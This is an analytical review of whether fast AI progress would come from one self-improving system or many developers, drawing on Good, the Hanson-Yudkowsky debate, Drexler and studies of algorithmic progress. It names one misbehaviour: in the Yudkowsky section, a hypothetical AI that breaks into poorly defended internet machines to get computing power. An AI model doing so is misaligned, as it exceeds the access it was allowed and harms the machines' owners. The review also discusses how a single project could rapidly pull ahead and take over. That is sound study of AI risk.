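# Many developers or one self-improving system: comparing two routes to fast, disruptive AI progress

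## What the two routes are and how they differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when developers use more computing power and when they find better methods for using it. For most of the field's history, only people searched for these methods, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

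AI progress could become fast and disruptive in two ways. On the centralised route, one system, or one developer's AI research operation, keeps improving its own successors. On the distributed route, many firms and research groups improve algorithms, often for particular tasks, and adopt one another's results, and none is far ahead. The two routes are likely to mix. For example, automated research might put one company well ahead for half a year before its rivals copy the results.

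### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Alan Turing, introduced the idea of a runaway loop in AI research in the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent ability of a Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". This would lead to an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant far faster progress than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

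Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) put the argument in the form that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

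Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the loop as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at AI research, among other things. This chain does not guarantee an explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identifies the key assumption as the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 per cent gain leads to 5 per cent in the next round, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21 per cent. If every round instead brings 10 per cent, fifty rounds multiply ability about 117 times. How long that takes depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build.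 Fifty rounds take half a century at a year each, but less than a year at a week each.

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, over repeated rounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, while Ord also counts cases where people still do almost all of the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. Ord's usage suits a comparison of routes better because it leaves room to ask how much of the loop AI has taken over so far.

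An intelligence explosion is the stronger claim that the loop makes capabilities rise ever faster for some period. Chan and colleagues picture years of advances happening in months or less. Exponential growth alone does not meet that standard, because the computing power behind AI has grown exponentially for a decade with people doing nearly all of the research. The definition in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) does mention exponential growth, however. The same study describes AI researchers as divided over whether an explosion is possible.

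### Three things that could be doing the improving

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. People give at least three answers and slide between them.

The oldest picture is of a single system that redesigns itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system that improves its own ability to improve, not just its performance on some task. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. The Gödel machine is still theoretical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, notes that such an agent would need complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems restrict what it could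 prove.

Companies are actually building something different, in which one developer's staff and a great many copies of its current model all work on the next model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the fully autonomous form of this an "intelligence recursion". It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which on paper is the labour of a million researchers. Even a tenfold speed-up, according to the paper, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. This lower figure is sensible because copies, like people, would duplicate one another's work and wait for experiments to finish.

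Part of this loop is already running. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, although people still chose most of the goals.

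The improver can also be a whole field with a shared stock of methods. For example, one group publishes a cheaper way to train models, and a company uses it to build a better coding assistant. A third group, which pays to use that assistant, finds a further saving and releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The first group starts its next project from that model. AI has helped to build better AI over repeated rounds, although no single system or company has improved itself. The loop depends on spillover, the share of one developer's advances that others obtain through papers, staff, open models, imitation or purchase.

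Good's argument also covers the route with many developers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as an argument about a feedback process in technology, which can run through a dispersed arrangement of AI agents, people and infrastructure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the coupling between several research actors among the factors that determine whether the loop amplifies itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its whole case on worldwide totals. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, the total should therefore rise fast enough to produce a century of technical progress in under ten years. This extrapolation may fail, but it doesn't depend on a single developer being ahead.

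The centralised route includes both the self-redesigning system and the single developer's research operation, while the distributed route is the whole field with its shared methods. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the leading developer closed tomorrow and its unpublished work was lost. If most of next year's progress would vanish, progress is centralised. If rivals would deliver nearly all of it a few months late, progress is distributed, no matter how automated each rival's laboratory is. Existing classifications do not help much with this distinction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, sorts systems by what they improve and how little they rely on people, but not by how many organisations share the improvement process.

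### Many developers or many systems

The word "distributed" can cause confusion because it can describe either many developers or many specialised AI systems that work together. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses the second meaning when it predicts that the coming change will be "plural, social" and will grow out of interaction among billions of people and AI agents. This may be right about how intelligence develops, but it does not follow that power or know-how will spread across many owners, because one company can own a very large society of agents.

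Either kind of distribution can occur without the other. The 10,000 research copies that Hendrycks and colleagues describe are many systems under one developer. Twenty companies that each sell a single general-purpose model of much the same design are many developers without a division of labour among systems. Genewein and colleagues describe both a centralised collective, which in the extreme case consists of copies of one base agent, and a decentralised one that grows out of a market for AI services, an idea from Eric Drexler. Good had earlier written that if machines communicate tightly enough, it is "a matter of definition" whether there is one machine or several. The two routes are therefore distinguished by the number of independent developers near the front, rather than the number of systems.

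### Four separate questions

The phrase "intelligence explosion" tends to suggest that progress is sudden, that it breaks with every trend, that one actor ends up on top, and that an AI improving itself is the cause. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separates these ideas in its discussion of "take-off", the transition from one level of frontier capability to a much higher one. Take-off is fast if it takes little time, discontinuous if it goes much faster than past trends would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else. Whether AI-driven feedback causes take-off is a separate question, and Carlsmith adds that such feedback need not come from a single system improving itself.

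These invented cases show how the answers can combine:

| Case | Fast? | Break with trend? | One actor far ahead? | AI feedback loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company automates its research and keeps the results secret | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Dozens of firms do research with one another's models | Yes | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| Chips pile up for years, then a university publishes the missing algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
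| Only one firm can afford the largest training runs | No | No | Yes | No |

The pile of chips is a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, which Carlsmith gives as an example of fast take-off without a feedback loop. The computers already exist, so everyone who reads the paper can use the new method at full scale within weeks. Fast progress can also be continuous, since a quantity that grows tenfold every year is still on trend.

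The usual mistake is to infer one column from another, especially to assume that fast progress will be concentrated in one project. Whether a fast self-improvement loop would stay with one project is an empirical question. Yudkowsky, who debated it with the economist Robin Hanson, discusses it under the title "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions".

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

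Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance for less computing power. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it combines hardware and algorithmic improvements on one scale.

Suppose a developer that trained a model on 1,000 chips now has 10,000 of the same kind, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given test score with a third of the computation. These gains multiply, so the developer has thirty times the effective compute, as if it had 30,000 chips and kept its old methods. Genewein and colleagues think that capability might grow in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly, and that nobody can yet say which, so the developer's models may not become thirty times as capable.

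For the field as a whole, they estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithms account for about 45 per cent of that growth. One estimate they cite puts the algorithmic factor at 6, which would raise the share to roughly 58 per cent. So about half of the growth comes from better methods, and the two routes are rival accounts of where those methods will come from.

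Genewein and colleagues report that past gains came largely from many small changes that added up, more than from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This pattern fits either route. Many groups can each contribute a small change, and an automated laboratory could produce thousands of them. Anthropic makes the case for automation with Claude, describing the work as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

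### Disruption

Disruption is change in work, security or institutions that arrives faster than people can adapt to it. Predicting it therefore requires an estimate of how fast people can adapt, as well as a forecast of AI capability. Genewein and colleagues mention the view that AI will prove a "normal technology", which would cause little disruption because its effects, though as deep as those of the internet, would arrive at a pace that societies can absorb.

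In biology, defence can lag behind attack. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. They are more hopeful about computer security, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Early experience there is less encouraging. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project to find weaknesses in important software, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious ones, and the bottleneck in defence shifted from finding flaws to repairing them.

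*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates take-off (how quickly capabilities improve) from diffusion (how quickly existing capabilities transform the economy). A jump in capability inside a laboratory may change nothing outside it for months. Conversely, Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve again, because so few organisations have made full use of existing ones.

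### The questions in order

Judging which route is under way means answering five questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Who improves the algorithms, and how long is the lag, the calendar time a follower needs to match the leader's present capability?
2. How fast does progress go with that number of contributors, and how much of the speed comes from AI's own help with the research?
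3. What effects does progress at that speed have on work, security and institutions, given how quickly each can adapt?
4. How well can outsiders see it coming, when one developer may keep its results private and many developers may combine theirs in ways that none of them planned?
5. What could go wrong on each route, and who would be in a position to stop it?

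## The arguments for one self-improving system and for many contributors

People argued over the two routes long before anyone could measure either. The fullest exchange took place in late 2008, on a blog that Robin Hanson shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men thought that machine intelligence could make growth far faster. They disagreed about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson called this question "locality" and wrote towards the end of the debate that it seemed to be "the real sticking point".

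### Yudkowsky's case for a fast local rise

Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would at some point go from modest ability to far beyond everyone else within weeks or even hours. He later added that a rise lasting two years would fit his argument just as well. He based the prediction on the idea that an AI, unlike every earlier source of progress, could redesign itself. Evolution built human brains, people used their brains to build up science, and science gave them better tools. None of those tools let people redesign the brain, so it has stayed much the same for ten thousand years.

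An AI need not have that limit. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm. If the AI finds a better algorithm, it can install it and work on the next problem with a better memory.

For the rise to stay with one project, that project must also need little outside help. Yudkowsky thought this was possible because he held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. Calculus is such an insight, because it makes many physics problems easier at once. A small team might find a few comparable insights about thinking. He also expected a well-designed mind to need little data and hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run one roughly as capable as a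 person. An AI that needed more computing power could rent it or break into poorly defended machines on the internet.

He saw little chance that rivals would share in the gains. The AI projects of 2008 had so little in common that an improvement to one hardly helped another. Even two AIs with identical code might struggle to share what they had learned. If each saw an apple and formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Improvements would therefore stay with the system that made them and help it make more.

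Small leads would also matter more than they do now. Yudkowsky imagined a race to copy human minds into computers, where they could run at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, they would do almost a year of thinking in fifty minutes. If one team found a way to think 50 per cent faster, and its rivals found it fifty minutes later, the first team would have had almost a year of thinking time to look for the next improvement. He acknowledged that the lead would not keep growing if each group got most of its research from other groups. The argument depends on how far the follower lags behind, compared with how long the leader takes to produce each new generation. A three-month lag matters little if each generation takes a year, but it could be decisive if each takes a week.

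### Hanson's case for many contributors

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which asks an investor for millions to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep the best tools to itself, use them to make better ones, and stay hidden until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what evidence should persuade the investor that this plan has even a tiny chance of working.

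Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have been so far ahead with such general tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because a few key insights are rarely enough. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of people who build and use them.

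Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to test the idea. The new software did not make Engelbart's engineers fast enough to produce another gain of the same size, and it did not change their brains. This is a reasonable answer, and it makes the dispute depend on how much each generation of tools speeds up work on the next, which neither man could measure for AI in 2008.

Hanson expected AI to follow the usual pattern. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most important features, from its content, the many small modular parts it accumulates. If architecture matters most, one clever design can win. If content matters most and developers follow common standards, the whole industry may grow very fast without any project getting far ahead, because each builds on the others' work. He compared minds to cities, whose parts depend on one another in so many ways that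 nobody knows enough to redesign a city from scratch.

Hanson also doubted that there were enough deep insights to find. Twenty of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a million times. He estimated that an AI that started out weak would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought this greatly overstated the difficulty of the early stages. He suggested two to six orders of magnitude of growth between the point where self-improvement takes hold and the invention of advanced nanotechnology, and expected further growth to be easy after that. That would take seven to twenty doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights might be enough.

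The debate also produced a list of conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when each win provides resources for the next. They shrink when firms need one another's products, when information leaks, and when shared standards help rivals use what leaks. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry brought much less lopsided victories. He attributed these smaller victories mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected the leaks to continue.

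### The reinvestment argument

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his side of the argument in economic terms. He asked whether, when a mind invests effort in improving itself, the improvement makes another one possible that is at least as large.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons that split uranium atoms released more neutrons, and the reaction's growth depended on k, the average number that each neutron led to. With k below 1, the reaction levelled off. At 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, and it grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The generation time in AI research corresponds to that delay.

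Yudkowsky describes three ways in which reinvestment in AI could turn out:

- **Returns well below 1.** Suppose that an amount of work *w* brings a gain of only log(*w*). With 1,000 units of work, the gain is 6.908. Adding that gain to the original effort raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Self-improvement fizzles out.
- **Returns slightly above 1.** AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential for decades. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
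- **Returns far above 1, with little delay.** The first system to reach this point rewrites its software or acquires more hardware, and uses the gains at once to find more. It does not have to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

In 2008 he had explained with calculus why he expected either the first outcome or the last. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the total paid is $10, then $20, then $30, so it grows as *y = mt*. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth depends on the total so far, and the equation *dy/dt = my* gives an exponential. Human knowledge seems to grow roughly exponentially even though human brains stay the same, so he assumed that *y = e^t* describes progress with an unchanging inventor. If the inventor improves along with the invention, the corresponding equation is *dy/dt = e^y*. Starting from zero, its solution is *y = −ln(1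 − t)*, which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

Yudkowsky did not expect a real AI to obey this formula. He used it only to argue that a loop of this kind should either stall or run away, and that a smooth, moderate rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson objected that in a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up and the result is usually still exponential growth. Anyone who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can get an equation that runs to infinity. Moderate growth also requires less exact conditions than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. If *dy/dt* equals the square root of *y*, for example, progress grows with the square of time, without stalling or exploding. Any power of *y* between zero and one gives similarly moderate growth.

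Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high comes from biology. Evolution improved brains by blind trial and error, yet it did not take ten times as long over each successive step towards human intelligence. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He infers that returns did not fall off on the way to the human level, and sees no reason why they should fall off just above it. Hanson answered that a factor of four is far from enough to show this. Yudkowsky concedes that natural selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which may explain why the later steps were quick. At most, the biological record suggests that much better minds are possible, and it is little help in judging whether a single project would build them alone.

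### What decides whether the gains stay in one place

High returns do not settle where the gains go. If knowledge breeds knowledge, the country that knows most should pull ever further ahead. Yet when Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3. China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Our ancestors did pull ever further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not cross to another species. An AI project could be in either position, and Yudkowsky lists the conditions that would favour each:

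| Condition | Favours the centralised route | Favours the distributed route |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI systems | Improvements fit only the system that made them | Developers can reuse one another's methods |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Selling a discovery earns more than hiding it |
| Number of leading projects | Few | Many |
| Source of a system's progress | Mostly its own work | Mostly work done elsewhere |
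| Effect of falling behind | Each step widens the gap | Followers catch up cheaply |
| Growth in hardware | One system can use it all coherently | Large systems split into parts with separate goals |

Some of these conditions can hold without the others, but sufficiently high returns would override the rest. If one simple trick gave overwhelming power within five seconds, a rival would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, however open the field had been. Yudkowsky called that case too extreme even for him, but he still expected a local rise, mainly because he expected high returns. Hanson's argument that designs would converge did make him take the distributed outcome more seriously, as did open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms.

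### How services could improve one another

Hanson's thousands of small insights came from people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could take over the work of finding them, leading to an intelligence explosion in which no AI rewrites itself. In this model, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a service performs a task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Over time, services come to cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

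The loop works like this:

1. AI research consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, proposing a design, training a system and testing the result.
2. Developers automate these tasks, often with a different specialised tool for each.
3. The tools produce a better component or a better tool. The developers test it and put it to use, but the tools that made it need not change themselves.
4. The next project starts with a better set of tools, so it needs less time and less human labour. Its results improve the tools again.
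5. As automation approaches every task in the process, the loop approaches full recursive self-improvement of the technology. Drexler's word for this is "asymptotically" recursive.

The stock of technology improves as a whole. A program that proposes new network designs, for example, can become obsolete without ever changing its own code. People can also set the goals and monitor the results without taking part in every step, so Drexler thinks human oversight need not slow the research much. He does not claim that self-modifying agents are impossible. Better tools would make them easier to build, but by then the services would already provide most of what people wanted from such an agent.

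This weakens one argument for the centralised route, since a fast loop does not need a single mind that understands and redesigns itself. One company could still own all the services, so the model is consistent with any number of developers.

A serious objection is that developers went on to train large general models, now called foundation models, on text of almost every kind instead of building thousands of separate services. One such model could translate, summarise and write code, often better than systems that specialists had built for a single task. Training on one kind of material improved performance on others. Whoever trains the best general model therefore gains an advantage in many services at once, while the cost of training keeps most firms out.

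Drexler replied in a 2023 retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He accepted that language models had developed differently from what he had anticipated, but thought his abstract account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well. The 2019 report gives him some support, since it had already distinguished what a system knows from what it does. A translation service, for example, may need broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. By the same reasoning, a general model that does a bounded job for a customer is providing a service, and its successor still comes from a research process with many tools and stages.

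The reply successfully defends the mechanism of recursive improvement. It gives less support to the expectation that components will be specialised and developed separately, because most AI services now run on general models from a few companies. Firms that build on those models can still find better ways to use them, but they depend on a few suppliers for the largest component.

### The patchwork hypothesis

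A newer version of the services idea starts from AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. The paper uses AGI to mean AI that can perform any task people routinely do.

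They give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary that no agent could have produced alone.

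Businesses have a reason to work this way because a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks. They buy cheaper models that are good enough, and progress comes partly from better systems for sending each task to the right agent. Agents with different tools, instructions and data also develop different strengths. To combine these strengths, the agents need a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let agents find and use tools and pass work to one another.

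Such standards reduce transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of getting agents to work together. While these costs remain high, the network stays sparse and general ability emerges slowly, if at all. If they fall to nearly zero, businesses could connect agents very quickly. The network's ability might also jump when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, even if the underlying models stay the same. There may be no clear moment when AGI arrives, since no single system would pass the test. People could also be part of the patchwork, supplying a narrow skill or doing physical work while the agents set the objectives.

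The paper supports this hypothesis with arguments and examples rather than measurements, and one of its premises has weakened. It cites evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but by late 2026, leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single agent with the right tools can now do all four jobs in the financial example. The case for a patchwork therefore depends more on differences in price, private data and access to tools than on a single agent being unable to do the work.

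Broad ability also isn't the same as recursive self-improvement. A network that writes excellent financial reports doesn't help improve the next generation of AI unless some of its members also do AI research and others can use their findings. To produce fast progress by the distributed route, the patchwork needs both independent owners and something like Drexler's loop.

### How the old positions have fared

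Yudkowsky's predictions about generality held up better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to replace a person at biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. He compared human-level skill in only one such field to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Hanson had put more faith in Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. Modern language models gain most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, using fairly simple architectures, and they work across a very wide range of subjects.

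But that text is a large part of everything people have written. Hanson insisted that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of human content, and it did, although not in the form he expected. The best evidence on the other side is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. But a program can generate its own practice in Go because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, while much of what a general model has to learn is harder to check.

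Hanson was closer to right about the need for an outside economy. The models that transformed the field needed vast amounts of computing power, and nothing like them has run on a desktop computer from 1996. Their developers depend on chip factories, power stations and data suppliers all over the world. This makes an unnoticed rise from a small, self-sufficient project much less plausible than it seemed in 2008, though it does not prove that intelligence requires so much hardware, since a far more efficient algorithm may exist.

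He was also right that designs would converge. Most leading language models now use some form of the transformer, so a better training method in one laboratory can often help another. Yudkowsky had pointed out that nobody could buy ready-made learned content and plug it into a new AI, but an open-weight model is now very nearly that. Engineers still cannot freely merge two models with different designs and histories, so Yudkowsky's apple problem has not disappeared. But developers can transfer skills by training one model on another's output, which does not require translating one network's internal concepts into the other's.

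Several companies now offer models of similar ability, and none has pulled far ahead. This supports Hanson's view, but less than it may seem to, because until recently people did nearly all the research. Yudkowsky expected the fastest rise only once an AI could do AI research for itself. He did say it would count somewhat against his view if programmers smoothly raised an AI to average human ability while it still could not improve itself. Something close to this has happened. He also ruled out a smooth climb from there past the level of a very smart person without an intelligence explosion. Over several years of releases, AI systems have passed most experts in parts of mathematics and programming. This casts doubt on his prediction, but the test he had in mind has only just begun, now that AI is doing a growing share of the research.

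### Premises still in dispute

The largest disagreement is still about returns to research. Better AI researchers find improvements faster, but the improvements may become harder to find. Neither the biological record nor a count of past breakthroughs can show which effect will be stronger in machine learning. The old question of whether progress comes from a few deep insights or many small ones also remains open. Small changes account for most past gains, but another idea as important as the transformer could still turn up.

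Sharing may not last either. Yudkowsky compares a developer in an open market to the novelist Stephen King, who sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other people's books with the proceeds. Companies sell access to their models because they benefit from trade in the same way. But if a discovery quickly leads to further discoveries, a company could gain more by using it than by selling it. The company might then keep its best model for its own research, and the leaks that Hanson relied on would reveal older and older results.

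Finally, if developers can raise their efficiency quickly with the chips they already have, the leader could go through several generations before a follower copies the first. If each generation instead needs larger experiments and new data centres, the delays give rivals time to catch up, and the companies whose products the leader needs have some leverage over it.

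## Finding out who makes the improvements and how fast they spread

A new AI model may beat the previous one because its developer used more computing power, the whole field has learned better methods, or the developer knows something its rivals don't. The centralised route depends heavily on private knowledge, since a company that automates its research gains little lasting advantage if its rivals soon learn the same things. To judge which route is under way, we need to know how much each of these three factors has contributed and how long rivals take to catch up.

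### Dividing progress into its parts

The most direct attempt at the division is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. They estimated the computation that went into training each model as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

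*ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε*

- **The left-hand side** is the log-odds of the score *y*. No score can go above 100 per cent, so raw points become harder to gain near the top. Log-odds have no such ceiling.
- ***β₀*** is the starting point, set by small developers' models in the earliest period.
- ***β log₁₀(C)*** is the effect of training computation *C*. The estimate of *β* is 0.789, which means that ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent.
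- ***δ*** is shared progress. It has one value for each of three periods, and covers whatever made models better across the field at the same level of computation.
- ***ν*** is the company effect, or "secret sauce". It measures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers, given the same computation and period.
- ***ε*** is everything left over, such as a model's specialisation or a training run that went unusually well.

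Dividing an effect by *β* and raising ten to the result converts it into a saving in computation. Shared progress has a value of 0.692 in the last period and *β* is 0.789, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much computation to get the same score. Nearly all of this gain had appeared by the middle period, which is a reason not to convert it into a steady annual rate.

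The same formula gives the company effects. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. These figures are less informative about the centralised route than they look, partly because there is some sign that the companies with the largest effects are those that concentrate on small models. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to pull ahead. Their coefficients imply roughly tenfold and ninefold advantages, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero.

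A company can show a large effect without doing original research, because the effect includes the benefit of training on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher may belong to someone else, and the computation that went into it doesn't count towards the student's total. Efficiency also varies within companies. After adjusting for company and period, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their computation as models at the 10th. If a company had a reliable secret method, its models would presumably vary less, although some of the variation must come from models being built for different purposes.

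The equation can also explain the difference between two particular models. At the frontier, the best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6. For efficiency, Mertens and colleagues compared the first model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent, Google's Flan UL2, with the smallest that later managed it, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The contributions, in log-odds, were:

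| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2, more than enough to account for the whole improvement. Computation accounts for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. In the second comparison, computation fell fiftyfold while the score stayed about the same. Shared and private methods contributed almost equally to that reduction, which is close to 8,000-fold if models from small developers are included.

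During those years, companies reached the frontier mainly by buying more chips. Private methods helped more with making existing abilities cheaper than with reaching the frontier. This is further evidence against a small, self-sufficient project pulling ahead, but a company with far more chips than anyone else could still do so.

The study has several limits. Its data end in March 2025, before AI did much of the work of AI research. It leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data do not include the computation used for that reasoning. Adding them makes the frontier depend less on training computation, although training computation remains the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues used only one other test, a set of hard mathematics problems. Shared progress on that test was elevenfold, and the other results were similar. Many of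 the 809 models are variants of about 200 base models, so they are not independent of one another. The training figures for several large closed models are outside estimates, though leaving those models out changes little.

The equation also treats each company's effect as fixed over time. If a company kept getting better at research, as the centralised route predicts, part of that improvement would show up in the leftover term, where nobody could tell it from good luck. A repeat of the analysis with newer data should let the company effects change.

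### Why methods and scale are hard to separate

The equation also treats a better method as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the computation a small model needs should also halve it for a very large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They began with an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the changes responsible.

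First they trained small models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements less than doubled the computation needed. The gains from the newer components also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would have made training 21.7 times more efficient, but all the changes combined made it only 7.9 times more efficient.

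Gundlach and colleagues then checked whether the gains grow with scale by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that many earlier language models used. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate that an LSTM would need about 352 times as much computation as an early transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a change in how developers divide computation between model size and training text, adds another factor of 3.7. With smaller changes included, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling together make up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

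This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that past gains came largely from many small changes. The two accounts are still partly compatible, because the experiments did not test better data or anything newer than 2023. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small improvements could account for the difference.

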